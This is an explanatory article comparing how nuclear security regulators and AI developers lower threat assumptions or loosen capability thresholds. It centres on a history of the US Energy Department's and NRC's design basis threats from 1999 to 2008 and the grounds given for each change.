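# Lowering postulated threat levels and changing AI danger thresholds

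## What is lowered when a threat level or threshold is revised

Organisations that guard against rare disasters have to decide in advance what to prepare for. A government tells the operator of a nuclear site how large an attack the site must withstand. A security service grades the chance of a terrorist attack. A company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models specifies how capable a model may become before the company has to guard it more closely. Any of them may later want to revise that decision. A revision that reduces the protection required is sometimes a sensible correction and sometimes a way out of an inconvenient promise, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

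### Three lines and the rule they share

A design basis threat describes the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, including their number, weapons, skills and inside help. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, gives governments a blank form for this in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021). The form has spaces for the attackers' number, explosives, willingness to die, help from insiders and ability to interfere with the supply chain. Governments usually keep the completed version secret. To fill it in, officials start from an assessment of all credible threats, drop the attackers who lack the means or the motive, group the rest into realistic types, adjust those types for policy reasons such as cost, and fit them to particular facilities. (The US Energy Department traditionally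 started from an intelligence assessment called the Postulated Threat.) The operator then works out how such attackers might strike the site and builds defences to stop them.

A threat level is a published grade for how likely analysts think an attack is. The United Kingdom has five: low, moderate, substantial, severe and critical. On the government's page *Terrorism and national emergencies*, "substantial" means that an attack is likely and "severe" that it is highly likely. These grades do not describe a particular attacker. They affect guards and barriers only through a second scale of "response levels", which security staff in government and some industries set. The UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006), published when ministers first made the system public, explains that these staff consider both the threat level and the weaknesses of their own sites.

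A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which an AI developer must apply stronger safeguards under its safety framework, the published policy on how it will judge and handle catastrophic risk from its models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update*, counted at least twelve companies with such frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), whose author had helped to develop the idea, gives a detailed example of a threshold. It describes a model that could coach a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. With the model's help, perhaps $50,000 and six months, the person would have more than, say, a 10% chance of success. Under this example, a developer may release such a model only where determined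 users would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot do this should neither release the model nor keep it.

The general form is that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if necessary to meet that requirement. Design basis threats and threat levels have the same form but different conditions. At a nuclear site, the condition is a hypothetical attack. The defences must be able to beat the assumed force on any given day, even if nobody ever attacks. A threat level depends on a judgement about the near future, which analysts keep revisiting. A capability threshold depends on a property of the model, which tests can at least in principle establish.

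### Which way is down

"Lowering" can therefore either loosen or tighten safety requirements. If a government that used to assume twelve attackers now assumes six, the site needs fewer guards. But safeguards arrive sooner if an AI developer lowers its threshold from a score of 50% on a test of dangerous skills to 30%, because models reach 30% earlier. Assuming a smaller attacking force thus corresponds to *raising* an AI threshold.

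Lowering a threat level, like assuming a smaller attacking force, suggests that less protection is needed, but it may not change any security measures in practice. ProtectUK's *Threat and Response Levels*, from a British police advice service, pairs both "substantial" and "severe" with the same "heightened" response, so a drop from severe to substantial leaves the response level unchanged. The UK Government warned in 2006 that a change in the national threat level would not necessarily change the response in any given sector.

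*Loosening* here means any change after which less protection is required against the same kind of attack or ability, whether the number went up or down. *Tightening* means any change after which more is required. A government that halves the assumed attacking force because its intelligence has improved has loosened the rule, though it may have been right to do so.

### What an organisation can revise

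The number that attracts attention is only one part of the rule. An organisation can loosen a rule without touching it.

| Part of the rule | At a nuclear site | In an AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The size, weapons and skills of the assumed attackers | The level of dangerous ability |
| Required safeguards | Defences able to defeat those attackers | Refusal training, monitoring, protection against theft of the model, or a pause |
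| Scope | Which sites and which attackers count | Which models and which harms count |
| Proof | What makes an attacker credible enough to include | Which tests, and how sure the developer must be |
| Procedure | Who reviews the threat, how often, and who decides | Who may amend the framework, and whom they must tell |

Changes to the trigger or the safeguards are fairly easy to spot, but changes to scope are harder to notice. The IAEA expects each state to choose a level of threat above which the state, rather than the site's operator, has the main duty to respond. If the state lowers that level, the operator has less to do, although the attackers are as dangerous as before. Whether protection gets worse depends on whether police or soldiers actually take over what the operator no longer has to do. AI frameworks don't provide for a second responder in this way, and their scope varies considerably.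 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) compared twelve frameworks and found that most concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously, while a minority also cover harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. A developer that removes a harm from its list ends the duties attached to it without changing any of the remaining thresholds.

The standard of proof matters most for borderline cases. Some rules require safeguards only once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, while stricter rules require them until tests can rule that ability out. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models because their testing could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. A rule that required positive proof might not have called for any protections on the same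 results. Developers can also leave a buffer by requiring safeguards when a model comes near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it, and shrinking that buffer also loosens the rule.

A change to the procedure for making revisions has no immediate effect on safeguards. The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, asks for written reasons for leaving out any attacker, and leaves the final decision to an authority appointed by the state. An AI developer, by contrast, typically writes its own framework, runs the tests and decides on amendments. If it dropped a requirement for its board to approve changes, this would not be a loosening by the definition above, but it would make the next loosening easier to carry out.

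### The grounds for loosening

An organisation that loosens a rule normally gives a reason. This section calls that stated reason the *ground*, to separate it from any pressure that may have prompted the change. A company in a hurry can say that its test was faulty, and that may be true. Outsiders can rarely inspect the motive, but they have a better chance of checking the ground if they know what kind of claim it is. There are roughly five kinds.

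New evidence may indicate that the danger is smaller. In *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland reduced*, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, announced a move from "severe" to "substantial", meaning that it now thought an attack was likely rather than highly likely.

A better measure may lower the estimate of a danger that has not changed. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a model can look dangerous in testing because it memorised similar tasks during training. Testing it on new tasks would then produce a lower score.

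Exposure may change, or somebody else may build a defence. A site that ships away its highly enriched uranium has less for thieves to take, and strict controls on DNA synthesis might stop a would-be bioterrorist even if a model gave him excellent advice. The IAEA cautions planners against dropping an attacker from the design basis threat because the site's existing defences would beat him. The operator might then remove those defences. Likewise, if a developer's filters already block dangerous requests, that suggests the company has met the requirement but doesn't justify abolishing it.

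The IAEA's guide explicitly allows governments to consider cost when deciding how capable an attacker to assume. They may weigh a facility's benefits to society, the consequences of a successful attack, and the cost of protection compared with that of protecting, for example, stocks of chemicals or explosives. The IAEA expected caution to raise the assumed threat and cost-benefit reasoning to sometimes lower it. The extreme case is infeasibility, where nobody knows how to build the required safeguard at any price.

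Finally, the Carnegie Endowment describes an "escape clause" that lets a developer stop honouring its commitments if a competitor that does not honour them is close to building more capable models.

One way to sort these grounds is by whether the reason would still hold for a richer organisation with no rivals, facing the same danger. New evidence, a better measure and changed exposure would still hold because they are claims about the danger, which outsiders can check against intelligence, test results or an inventory of what is on the site. Cost and competition mostly would not, because they concern what the organisation can afford and its position relative to rivals. The cost of safeguards and the existence of rival developers do not change whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

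The division is not perfectly clean. A government's cost–benefit analysis is supposed to count everybody's costs, whereas a company is likely to start with its own. The argument from competitors also includes a claim about danger, that a careless rival would cause the harm anyway and so restraint adds little safety. This claim could be true, but supporting it would take evidence about how close and how careless the rival is, and that evidence could not show that the developer's own model had become less dangerous.

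### One model, three ways out

Take an invented developer. Under its framework, safeguards are due when a model scores 50% on a suite of 100 tasks, 60 in biology and 40 in chemistry. Its new model solves 55 of them, 27 in biology and 28 in chemistry, so the safeguards are due. (Real rules of this type exist. Bengio and colleagues list xAI and Magic as developers whose frameworks set thresholds by benchmark scores.)

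The developer could raise the trigger to 60%, but to justify that it would need evidence about what people can do with a model that scores between 50% and 60%, since the score itself is not in dispute. It might run a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory stand-ins for the hardest steps of making a weapon, half with help from such a model and half without. If the helped group did no better, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference, the old trigger was probably too cautious. A few months without a disaster after release would be much weaker evidence, because such disasters are rare anyway.

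The developer could instead narrow the scope to biology. The model solved 27 of the 60 biology tasks (45%), which is below the unchanged threshold of 50%. The developer would then have to justify excluding chemistry, where the model scored 70%, and the biology score is irrelevant to that decision. It would have to show that the chemical weapons in question fall short of catastrophe, or that some other rule covers them.

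Replacing the test is the hardest change to judge. Suppose 20 of the tasks had leaked onto the web before training, and the model solved 18 of those but only 37 of the other 80, or about 46%. The leak is a good reason to write a new suite but a much weaker reason to skip the safeguards. With 80 independent tasks, the standard error is about 5.6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true ability of 50%. A rule that requires safeguards until the developer can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold would therefore still require them.

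Now suppose that nothing leaked and the new suite is harder. The model scores 42% on it, below the unchanged threshold of 50%. Giving both suites to human experts can expose the problem. If they score 80% on the old suite and 60% on the new one, the old threshold was five-eighths of expert performance. The equivalent threshold on the new suite is 37.5%, which the model exceeds, so the developer loosened the rule by keeping the threshold at 50%. Scaling the threshold in proportion is crude, and a careful developer would also compare several older models, but it is enough to reveal the error here.

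### The credibility problem

A threshold is less reassuring if whoever set it can change it, particularly if they do so just as it begins to constrain them. Yet a threshold that can never change may end up guarding against the wrong threat. According to *Nuclear Security*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the US Energy Department's design basis threat obsolete, and the department then took almost two years to produce a new one. AI developers have less to go on than the department did. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues still found no clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable or for matching safeguards to capabilities. Some of the first thresholds are probably set at the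 wrong level, and it is hard to say whether they are too high or too low.

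## The US Energy Department's assumed attacking force, 1999–2008

The US Energy Department is responsible for the laboratories and plants that make and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, and for former production sites that still hold weapons material. Between 1999 and 2008 it issued five successive policies on the attackers these sites must be able to defeat. It assumed a larger force in 2003 and a much larger one in 2004, partly reversed the increase in 2005, and in 2008 let requirements vary more from site to site. Civil reactors come under a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission standard, and the department's own reactor orders date from 2025–26. The numbers of attackers are secret, but GAO auditors read several of the classified documents and published comparisons, so outsiders can follow most of the argument without the exact figures.

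The most sensitive sites hold what the department calls Category I material: assembled weapons and test devices, and specified quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in fairly pure forms. Contractors run the sites and employ the guards. To test the defences, the department uses computer simulations, advice from US Special Forces and mock attacks. It then rates each site's risk with an equation that compares the assumed attackers' capabilities with the site's protection. If the department assumes a stronger attacker, a site with the same guards gets a worse rating, so GAO wrote in 2004 that some sites should be rated at higher risk under the new standard than under the old one. Tightening the standard makes the department's own sites look worse until it pays for more protection, which gives it a motive to loosen the standard again.

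### A late assessment and a "funding basis threat"

The department's last design basis threat before the attacks of September 2001 dated from 1999. According to GAO, the department took the number of attackers directly from the 1998 Postulated Threat, which the Defense Intelligence Agency and other government bodies had written. Every site with Category I material had to be able to defeat the same fairly small group. When the department reviewed how it had set earlier design basis threats, it found signs of political and budgetary pressure and an apparent wish to get by with fewer guards, so budgets probably influenced the numbers more than the procedure suggests.

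Within hours of the September 2001 attacks, the sites moved to a higher state of readiness, which required nearly 30 extra measures, such as searching more vehicles, keeping possible truck bombs further away and putting more guards on duty with heavier weapons. The sites told GAO that this cost each of them between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week in unplanned spending, or very roughly $1 million to $10 million a year. Most of it went on overtime. The department's inspector general found in 2003 that the long hours had left guards tired and less ready to fight, made it harder to retain them, and cut into their training and mock attacks. One site put off buying weapons and ammunition that could stop an armoured vehicle because of the cost of heightened readiness. Most sites had not tested whether the extra measures would help against a larger group of attackers.

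In October 2001 the Secretary of Energy ordered the sites to plan for "denial", which people in the department usually took to mean keeping terrorists from ever reaching certain kinds of material. The sites never finished carrying out the order. They disagreed about what it meant, and some estimated that full compliance would cost between $30 million and $200 million.

The department already knew that protection was expensive before it decided how much it needed. It was waiting for a new Postulated Threat, which the intelligence agencies had planned to finish by April 2002 but released about nine months late, in January 2003. Officials blamed the agencies' other work after the attacks and sharp disputes about how large and capable future attackers would be and what resources it would take to meet them. It is odd that an intelligence assessment involved a dispute about resources, since the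 price of guards does not affect how many people a terrorist group can recruit. GAO did not report whether the dispute changed the final estimate, but budget concerns may have influenced the Postulated Threat itself as well as the department's later decisions.

The department worked for 21 months and wrote four drafts before the Deputy Secretary signed the new design basis threat in May 2003. Until then, the 1999 version remained the official standard. Officials at every level told GAO that concern about resources had played a large part in developing the new one. Some called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against.

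The 2003 policy assumed more attackers than the 1999 one. It also assumed that they would be willing to die, and it added new dangers such as aircraft and radiological, chemical and biological sabotage. Some of these additions had little content. For example, sites had to protect against chemical sabotage to "industry standards", but GAO had reported two months earlier that none existed. Only the sites and convoys that handled complete weapons had to prepare for a number of attackers near the lower end of the range in the Postulated Threat. The other sites with Category I material could plan for a significantly smaller group, about the size that the department had assumed in the early 1980s. The requirements were still stricter than in 1999, but most sites could plan for a much smaller force than the intelligence agencies thought they might face.

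### The department's reasons for a smaller force

The department's Office of Security gave GAO three reasons for departing from the intelligence assessment.

Officials said they had believed, mistakenly, that the Postulated Threat applied only to sites handling complete weapons and test devices. That would have left the department free to choose its own number of attackers for a plant that only stored plutonium. GAO found that the 1998 and 2003 assessments both covered weapons and weapons material without distinguishing between them. Anyone with clearance to read the 2003 assessment could have corrected the mistake, because it expressly included research facilities with weapons components or material.

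Officials also argued that the higher numbers described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, whereas a design basis threat looks only five years ahead. Some American bases are in countries where terrorists get help from local governments and people. The department's sites are all in the United States, where a large armed group would find it harder to operate. Unlike the mistake about coverage, these are real arguments about the danger. GAO replied that the 1998 assessment had distinguished between attackers abroad and at home, and that the 2003 assessment, written after the September 2001 attacks, no longer did. This is a good answer on geography, because it means the intelligence agencies had considered the distinction and dropped it, but it doesn't address timing. A large force may well have been less likely within five years than within ten, and the department's experts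 may have had good grounds for thinking so. However, most sites expected to need between two and five years to meet the new standard even with enough money, so a site that took five years would have finished its defences just as the forecast they were based on ran out.

The department's last reason for going below the Postulated Threat was that it was a reference guide and did not have to be followed rigidly. This was correct, since the intelligence agencies had written that nobody should use the assessment as the sole basis for security requirements. But being allowed to depart from an estimate is not a reason to go below it, and in 1999 the department had adopted the agencies' estimate exactly.

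The order of events also counts somewhat against the department. Its draft of August 2002 was the first to assume different forces at different sites, five months before the intelligence agencies released their assessment. The department did not take the finished assessment into account until its draft of April 2003, a month before it issued the final policy. Officials seem to have chosen the policy's main feature first and explained the gap afterwards. This is not conclusive, since the department's own security staff had helped to write the Postulated Threat and may have known what it was likely to say.

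### Stolen weapons and stolen material

The department called its new method the graded threat approach. It assumed that more terrorists would come for a complete weapon than for loose material, because it judged that a weapon would attract them more. The approach also set different goals for guards. Where thieves might take a weapon, guards had to stop them before they could take it. At other sites, it was generally enough to keep the thieves from getting away and to recapture the material.

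Terrorists who are willing to die don't need to escape, so recapture would come too late if they could build a crude nuclear device inside the building and set it off there. Officials in the department's inspection office therefore argued that any site where this was possible should meet the same requirements as a site with complete weapons, because the worst outcome at both was a nuclear explosion. GAO agreed that the difference between the two kinds of explosion was too small to justify assuming fewer attackers.

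The 2003 policy contained a partial remedy. The Secretary could designate a site as having an "improvised nuclear device concern", and guards there would have to keep attackers away from the material or stop them from finishing their task. But a designated site would still have planned for the smaller force, and the Secretary had designated none by April 2004.

One possible defence of the graded approach is that equally bad outcomes need not be equally likely. Fewer terrorists might try to build a device on the spot if that were much harder than using a stolen weapon. The department cited expert opinion for its distinction. Peter Stockton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has repeatedly criticised security at these sites, claimed that using a stolen weapon would be harder. According to George Lobsenz's report in *Defense Daily* in August 2008, Stockton pointed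 to studies indicating that a device made from highly enriched uranium would be easier to set off than a warhead with sophisticated locks. Outsiders cannot determine whether the department or Stockton is right.

Some officials in the Energy and Defense Departments rejected the graded approach because they thought the department should not adjust the number of attackers to suit the target. How much protection a building deserves depends on what the country can bear to lose, which does not change how many trained people a terrorist group can assemble. If the department wants to spend less on protecting the plutonium store than the warhead plant, it can say so openly and accept a higher risk of defeat at the store. If it instead assumes that fewer attackers will come to the store, both sites can pass their tests and nobody has to state that one is less safe. The objection goes a little too far,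 because the target does have some bearing on the numbers: according to the Postulated Threat, a group might send a larger force to achieve an important strategic goal. But a nuclear explosion on American soil would presumably qualify as such a goal, whichever building it happened in.

### The increase of October 2004

The department conceded much of this within months. It had finished studying the risk of improvised devices early in 2004, and GAO later credited it with issuing immediate, far-reaching orders that April to strengthen security at sites with Category I material. In October it replaced the 2003 policy with a more demanding one. GAO attributed the change to its own recommendations, criticism in Congress and a new review of intelligence data. The department gave the sites until October 2008 to comply.

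The department also changed how it made such decisions. GAO had complained that the usual procedure, which let every affected office and contractor comment on drafts, was too slow for the circumstances. The department agreed, and GAO recorded when it closed the recommendation that the Deputy Secretary had issued later versions directly. The 2004 increase came 17 months after the policy it replaced. Only 14 months later, the department used the same faster procedure for the 2005 reduction, although GAO had asked for it as a way to respond to a growing threat.

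The department's energy, science and environmental clean-up offices had five sites with Category I material. Their security officials gave GAO a preliminary estimate that the new requirement would cost an extra $384 million to $584 million over several years. GAO also interviewed 105 guards at these sites, about a tenth of the total. It picked them at random but warned that their answers did not necessarily represent the whole force. Sixty-five rated their site's current readiness as high, but 74 were not at all confident that they could defeat the attackers in the 2004 policy. Some expected to be outgunned. The guards' other answers make these doubts plausible. Sixty-six said their radios were not always dependable. Of the 84 who had taken part in mock attacks, 38 thought the exercises unrealistic, and some guards said that safety rules had stopped them from running up stairs, climbing fences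 or breaking the speed limit in a patrol car.

The department proposed turning the guards into an "elite force" modelled on the Special Forces. Its officials thought this would take about five years and would not bring its full benefit until fiscal year 2010, after the 2008 deadline.

The weapons laboratories and plants, which the semi-independent National Nuclear Security Administration runs for the department, were meanwhile struggling to meet the weaker policy of 2003. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Implementation of the 2003 Design Basis Threat* (2005) reported in October that the sites had received $141 million of the roughly $203 million they had estimated they needed for the previous two years. They had postponed basic purchases such as protective vests and ammunition, and had left about 87% of the planned upgrades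 for the final year before the deadline. In fiscal year 2004, guards worked overtime at a rate of 42% at Sandia National Laboratories and 28% at Y-12, the Tennessee plant that holds the country's main store of highly enriched uranium. Department officials told the auditors that they could not keep this up.

### The reduction of November 2005

A month later the department lowered the assumed threat. The public part of the Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)* (2005) is a cover page with an approval date of 29 November 2005 and a note that the order is classified. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from POGO's sources inside the government. According to POGO, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman cut the number of assumed attackers by roughly 25% at most sites, including those where terrorists might assemble a device on the spot. The exceptions were Pantex, the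 Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, and the office that transports weapons and material around the country, both of which stayed at the 2004 level.

POGO could not print the actual numbers, so it described most of them relative to the 19 men who carried out the September 2001 attacks. Its reports *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2006) and *Transforming the U.S. Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) together give the following series.

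| Policy | Assumed attackers, according to POGO | Deadline for sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Two-thirds of the 2003 figure | Already in force |
| 2003 | Fewer than half of 19 | 2006 |
| 2004 | Close to 19 | 2008 |
| 2005 | About three-quarters of 19 at most sites | 2008 |

These figures are rough, and those for 2003 ignore the difference between weapons sites and other sites. Still, if the 2003 figure was nine at most, the 1999 figure was six at most and the 2005 figure was about 14. POGO described the 2005 change as a return to something closer to the 2003 policy, but by its own numbers the new requirement was about halfway between the 2003 and 2004 requirements. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Energy, Science, and Environment Sites' Implementation of the Design Basis* (2006) supports this reading, since it treats the 2005 policy as a second, stricter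 stage for sites that had met the 2003 policy. The 2005 change still loosened the 2004 requirement, but sites had until 2008 to meet that requirement, so most of them lost only promised future protection and did not have to cut any guards.

POGO said the department lowered the assumed threat because of cost. It wrote in 2009 that the department had concluded that the 2004 policy would cost too much, and that in January 2006 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration decided that even the 2005 policy was unaffordable under the White House's budget caps. According to Lobsenz, some people jokingly called the 2005 version the "dollar-based threat". Lobsenz also reported another view, that intelligence agencies had overstated or poorly understood the threat to particular sites, leading the department to demand too much. In March 2008 the department's head of security, Glenn Podonsky,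 told a House subcommittee that the 2005 policy rested on "intelligence data that is rather dated" and needed another hard look.

The evidence for the budget explanation is better. That explanation fits the shortfalls the inspector general documented a month before the cut and what officials had told GAO about the 2003 policy. Podonsky testified more than two years after the cut, about whether to keep the level it had set, so his testimony can't explain why the department made it. Old intelligence also doesn't necessarily overstate a threat. Lobsenz reported the officials' doubts in general terms and did not present them as the stated reason for the 2005 cut. If the doubts did prompt it, something must have changed after the intelligence review that had helped to justify the increase 14 months earlier, and the department has not said publicly what that was. On the other hand, POGO was campaigning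 for the department to close sites, and it relied heavily on unnamed sources. The exemption for Pantex and the transport office doesn't favor either explanation, because the department might have spared the places with complete weapons whether it was short of money or had received better intelligence.

The two explanations can both be true. Officials facing a bill of several hundred million dollars have a reason to re-examine an estimate they would otherwise have left alone, and they may find real faults in it. But they should then be able to show that they would have accepted the same correction if it had made protection more expensive.

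### Exemptions and Graded Security Protection

The department could relieve a site by lowering the assumed threat, or by keeping the standard and excusing the site from meeting it. Bodman excused Y-12, which could not meet even the 2003 policy. POGO calculated that this left the site nearly 300 guards short. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that officials acknowledged the failure and described the arrangement as an "extension" until a new storage building was ready. In a letter to Bodman, POGO asked what the point of such a standard was.

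A waiver does have some advantages over assuming a weaker attacker, though. According to GAO, the department's rules required a site with a waiver to compensate for the weakness, for example by adding guards or curtailing operations. A site could get an "exception", which left it vulnerable, only if it could not feasibly fix the problem and no substitute was adequate. In either case, the site still officially falls short, a named official has to approve the shortfall, and the approval can expire. If the department assumes a weaker attacker instead, the same site with the same guards may comply, and nobody has to explain its weaknesses.

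This advantage disappears if sites can count on being excused indefinitely. The Inspector General found in December 2006 that some sites expected to be exempt from the 2005 policy because they would eventually get rid of their material. The policy let such sites use temporary measures instead of permanent construction, but the measures had to give full protection. One site called itself "non-enduring" although it would have Category I material until at least 2014. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, near San Francisco, got an exemption from the 2005 policy for the same reason. In April 2008 its guards lost a mock battle against a force of the size assumed in 2003.

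Fewer than half of eleven sites would meet the 2005 policy by its 2008 deadline, according to an unreleased GAO briefing from July 2007 that POGO obtained. Before the deadline arrived, the Department of Energy cancelled the November 2005 order and replaced it with its *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008), which it approved on 12 August 2008.

This order is also secret. POGO's sources said that Pantex and the transport office would stay at about the 2004 level, that requirements would fall at some other sites, and that a committee of experts would study what each site needed. Lobsenz's sources said the policy came partly from new intelligence analyses that gave a better picture of the threat to particular sites. "When DOE can't meet its own rules, it changes the rules," Stockton said in POGO's *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures*.

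His colleague Danielle Brian asked why sites guarding the same uranium and plutonium should have different requirements. An underground vault in the Nevada desert needs fewer guards than an old building in a California suburb to beat the same attackers, but planners should account for that by testing each site against a common force, not by assuming fewer attackers in Nevada. Intelligence that a particular group could not operate near a particular site would justify assuming a smaller force there, and perhaps the department had such intelligence. But with requirements set site by site, critics no longer have a single number to follow. Even POGO could only say in 2009 that it believed some sites might end up below the 2003 level.

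The 2008 policy lasted eight years. The department went back to the old name when it replaced the policy with the Department of Energy's *DOE O 470.3C, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2016), approved on 23 November 2016. The public notice of this order doesn't explain the change, so it is unclear why the department acted, or whether it raised or lowered the requirements. The department amended the order in September 2020. Oak Ridge Today reported that management had described the draft amendment as reflecting recent intelligence about drones and proposing requirements to deal with them, which sounds like a tightening. A second amendment, the Department of Energy's *DOE O 470.3C Chg 2 (LtdChg), Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2024), followed in February 2024 without a published reason.

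### Moving the material instead

Throughout these years the department could also save money by gathering its material in fewer places and guarding only those. Some sites could do this on their own grounds. Savannah River in South Carolina kept its material in three widely separated areas and planned to move it all into one by 2007. GAO reported that this would free more than 100 of the site's roughly 550 guards and could save over $100 million on meeting the 2004 policy. In October 2006 the Y-12 National Security Complex (2006) announced that it had moved a large amount of uranium within the plant, reducing the number of areas that needed the highest protection.

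POGO thought the department could go much further. Stockton told a House subcommittee in 2006 that the government would spend an enormous amount guarding material that duplicated work done elsewhere or served no purpose. The group estimated that halving the number of sites could save $3 billion.

Moving material between sites proved much harder than moving it within one. Hanford, in Washington State, had planned to send most of its material to Savannah River by the end of fiscal year 2006. But Savannah River could not store some of the material in its existing form and had no facilities for disposing of it permanently, and the transport office could carry only limited amounts. The department postponed the shipments, leaving Hanford to spend about $85 million a year protecting what it still had. Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned to dilute its uranium into a less dangerous form, but the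 work would not start until fiscal year 2009 and would take three years. Without dilution, the laboratory expected to pay about $43 million more for each year the material stayed.

The Inspector General described one unnamed site that had planned to ship its material away, then received orders to keep it until 2035, and then to plan on shipping it after all, within less than two and a half years. No other site had approval to take the material, and even with approval, the shipments would have taken three to six years. The department had set up a committee in 2005 to sort out such problems, but its leadership kept changing, and by September 2006 there was still no formal decision on where the material should go. POGO counted only one facility, at Los Alamos, that the department had emptied.

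Consolidation has its own risks, since attackers can target the convoys and the receiving site becomes a more valuable target. It is also slow, and attackers can strike before it is finished, so it could not have replaced the 2004 increase, at least not for the first few years. But as material left each site, the department would have had a reason to reduce protection there that outsiders could check. Instead, the department reduced the requirement in 2005 while most of the material stayed where it was. It expected to clear Livermore by 2012.

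## Security rules for civil reactors, 2003 and 2025–26

The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to design basis threats has no clause on lowering one that a government has already adopted, but it doesn't forbid doing so. Some of the events that it says should prompt a review would favor a reduction, such as returning highly enriched uranium to the country it came from, switching to less dangerous material or improving a site's safety. Others would usually raise the assumed threat, such as an attack anywhere in the world that changes how officials see the danger.

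The guide is more definite about increases than about reductions. If a review finds that the national threat assessment misses a credible threat, the government should revise the assessment and, if the change is substantial, the design basis threat too. The guide gives no matching instruction for an assessment that includes too much. It also warns that defences built only for known threats may fail against future ones, and suggests that new sites could plan for stronger attackers than the current assessment describes, because adding defences to a working site can be expensive. A government that took this advice would keep some margin and be slow to give it up. But the guide isn't binding, and it sets no standard of proof for a reduction.

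Site operators have a say throughout, though they do not make the final decision. They can propose a review, share what they know about local threats and, if the regulator asks, explain how a possible decision would affect their costs. Consulting them is sensible, since a regulator that knows nothing about costs may demand something unworkable, but it also lets a company that pays for guards argue that the rules should assume weaker attackers. The IAEA's sequence offers some protection against this. Officials describe the likely attackers before they adjust for cost, so they can see what the adjustment removed, whereas the American regulator did both at once in 2003.

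### How the 2003 threat took shape

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an independent agency that licenses civil reactors in the United States. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the NRC first wrote a design basis threat for power plants in the late 1970s. Before 2003, it had changed the threat only once, adding vehicle bombs after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. Plants have to stop attackers from sabotaging equipment and releasing radiation, but they do not have to defend against an "enemy of the United States". That exemption dates from 1967, when officials had in mind a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant.

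After September 2001, the NRC's threat analysts reviewed intelligence on terrorist attacks worldwide. They discarded capabilities that a foreign army was more likely to have than a terrorist group. For each remaining capability, they considered how often terrorists had used it, whether they had done so in stable countries or in civil wars, and how well guarded the targets were. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They had considered a larger number but thought the authorities would be more likely to detect a bigger group before it attacked. They also doubted that several teams like those of September 2001 would all attack the same plant.

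In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to plant owners, state governments and other federal agencies, and held meetings about it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to several parts. The main elements of the draft then changed.

| Element | Industry's objection | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision, April 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None that GAO reported | Within the range of most known cells | Accepted |
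| Vehicle bomb | Improbable, and some sites lacked the land to keep a vehicle far enough away | Cut to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Too costly to defend against, or typical of an enemy state | Several removed, others kept | Two more removed |
| Inside help | No cost-effective defence against a violent insider | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring staff |
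| Weight each attacker carries | None that GAO reported | Set by how far attackers would rely on speed | Reduced |

The association objected that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It said another weapon would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and that preparing for a violent insider would cost a site $2 million to $8 million for equipment and $5 million a year for staff.

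The analysts justified the smaller vehicle bomb partly with evidence that terrorists had rarely used one as large as the draft's, and partly by saying that the larger size would not be reasonable or practical. One commissioner wanted to keep the larger bomb and exempt sites with too little land. This seems the better answer to the industry's point about space, because sites with enough room could have prepared for the larger bomb.

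The analysts said they had dropped some weapons because terrorists seldom used them in assaults. Yet they recommended some of the same weapons for the separate design basis threat that covers private facilities holding weapons material. Terrorists' past use of a weapon is the same whichever facility is being protected, so it doesn't explain the different recommendations. The analysts may have had a different and reasonable argument in mind, that thieves would come better equipped than saboteurs because thieves also have to fight their way out.

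The commissioners then removed two weapons that the analysts had decided to keep. The analysts had reported that one had been found in weapons caches in the United States, although nobody had used it there. The other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The decision document contained no reason for either removal. In the individual votes, one commissioner called the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely but wanted to know whether a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against them. A commissioner who wanted to keep both weapons told GAO he thought defending against one of them was affordable. The commission also ordered a study of what defending against one of the weapons would involve and cost, but removed the weapon before it had the results.

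The commission gave up part of a proposed increase but did not loosen a rule already in force. The final version assumed more attackers, more weapons and a larger vehicle bomb than the previous one, and the industry estimated that its security improvements since September 2001 had cost over $1.2 billion. The commission still had to show, as an agency loosening an existing rule would, that its lower estimate of the attackers came from evidence about them.

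### An appearance of industry influence

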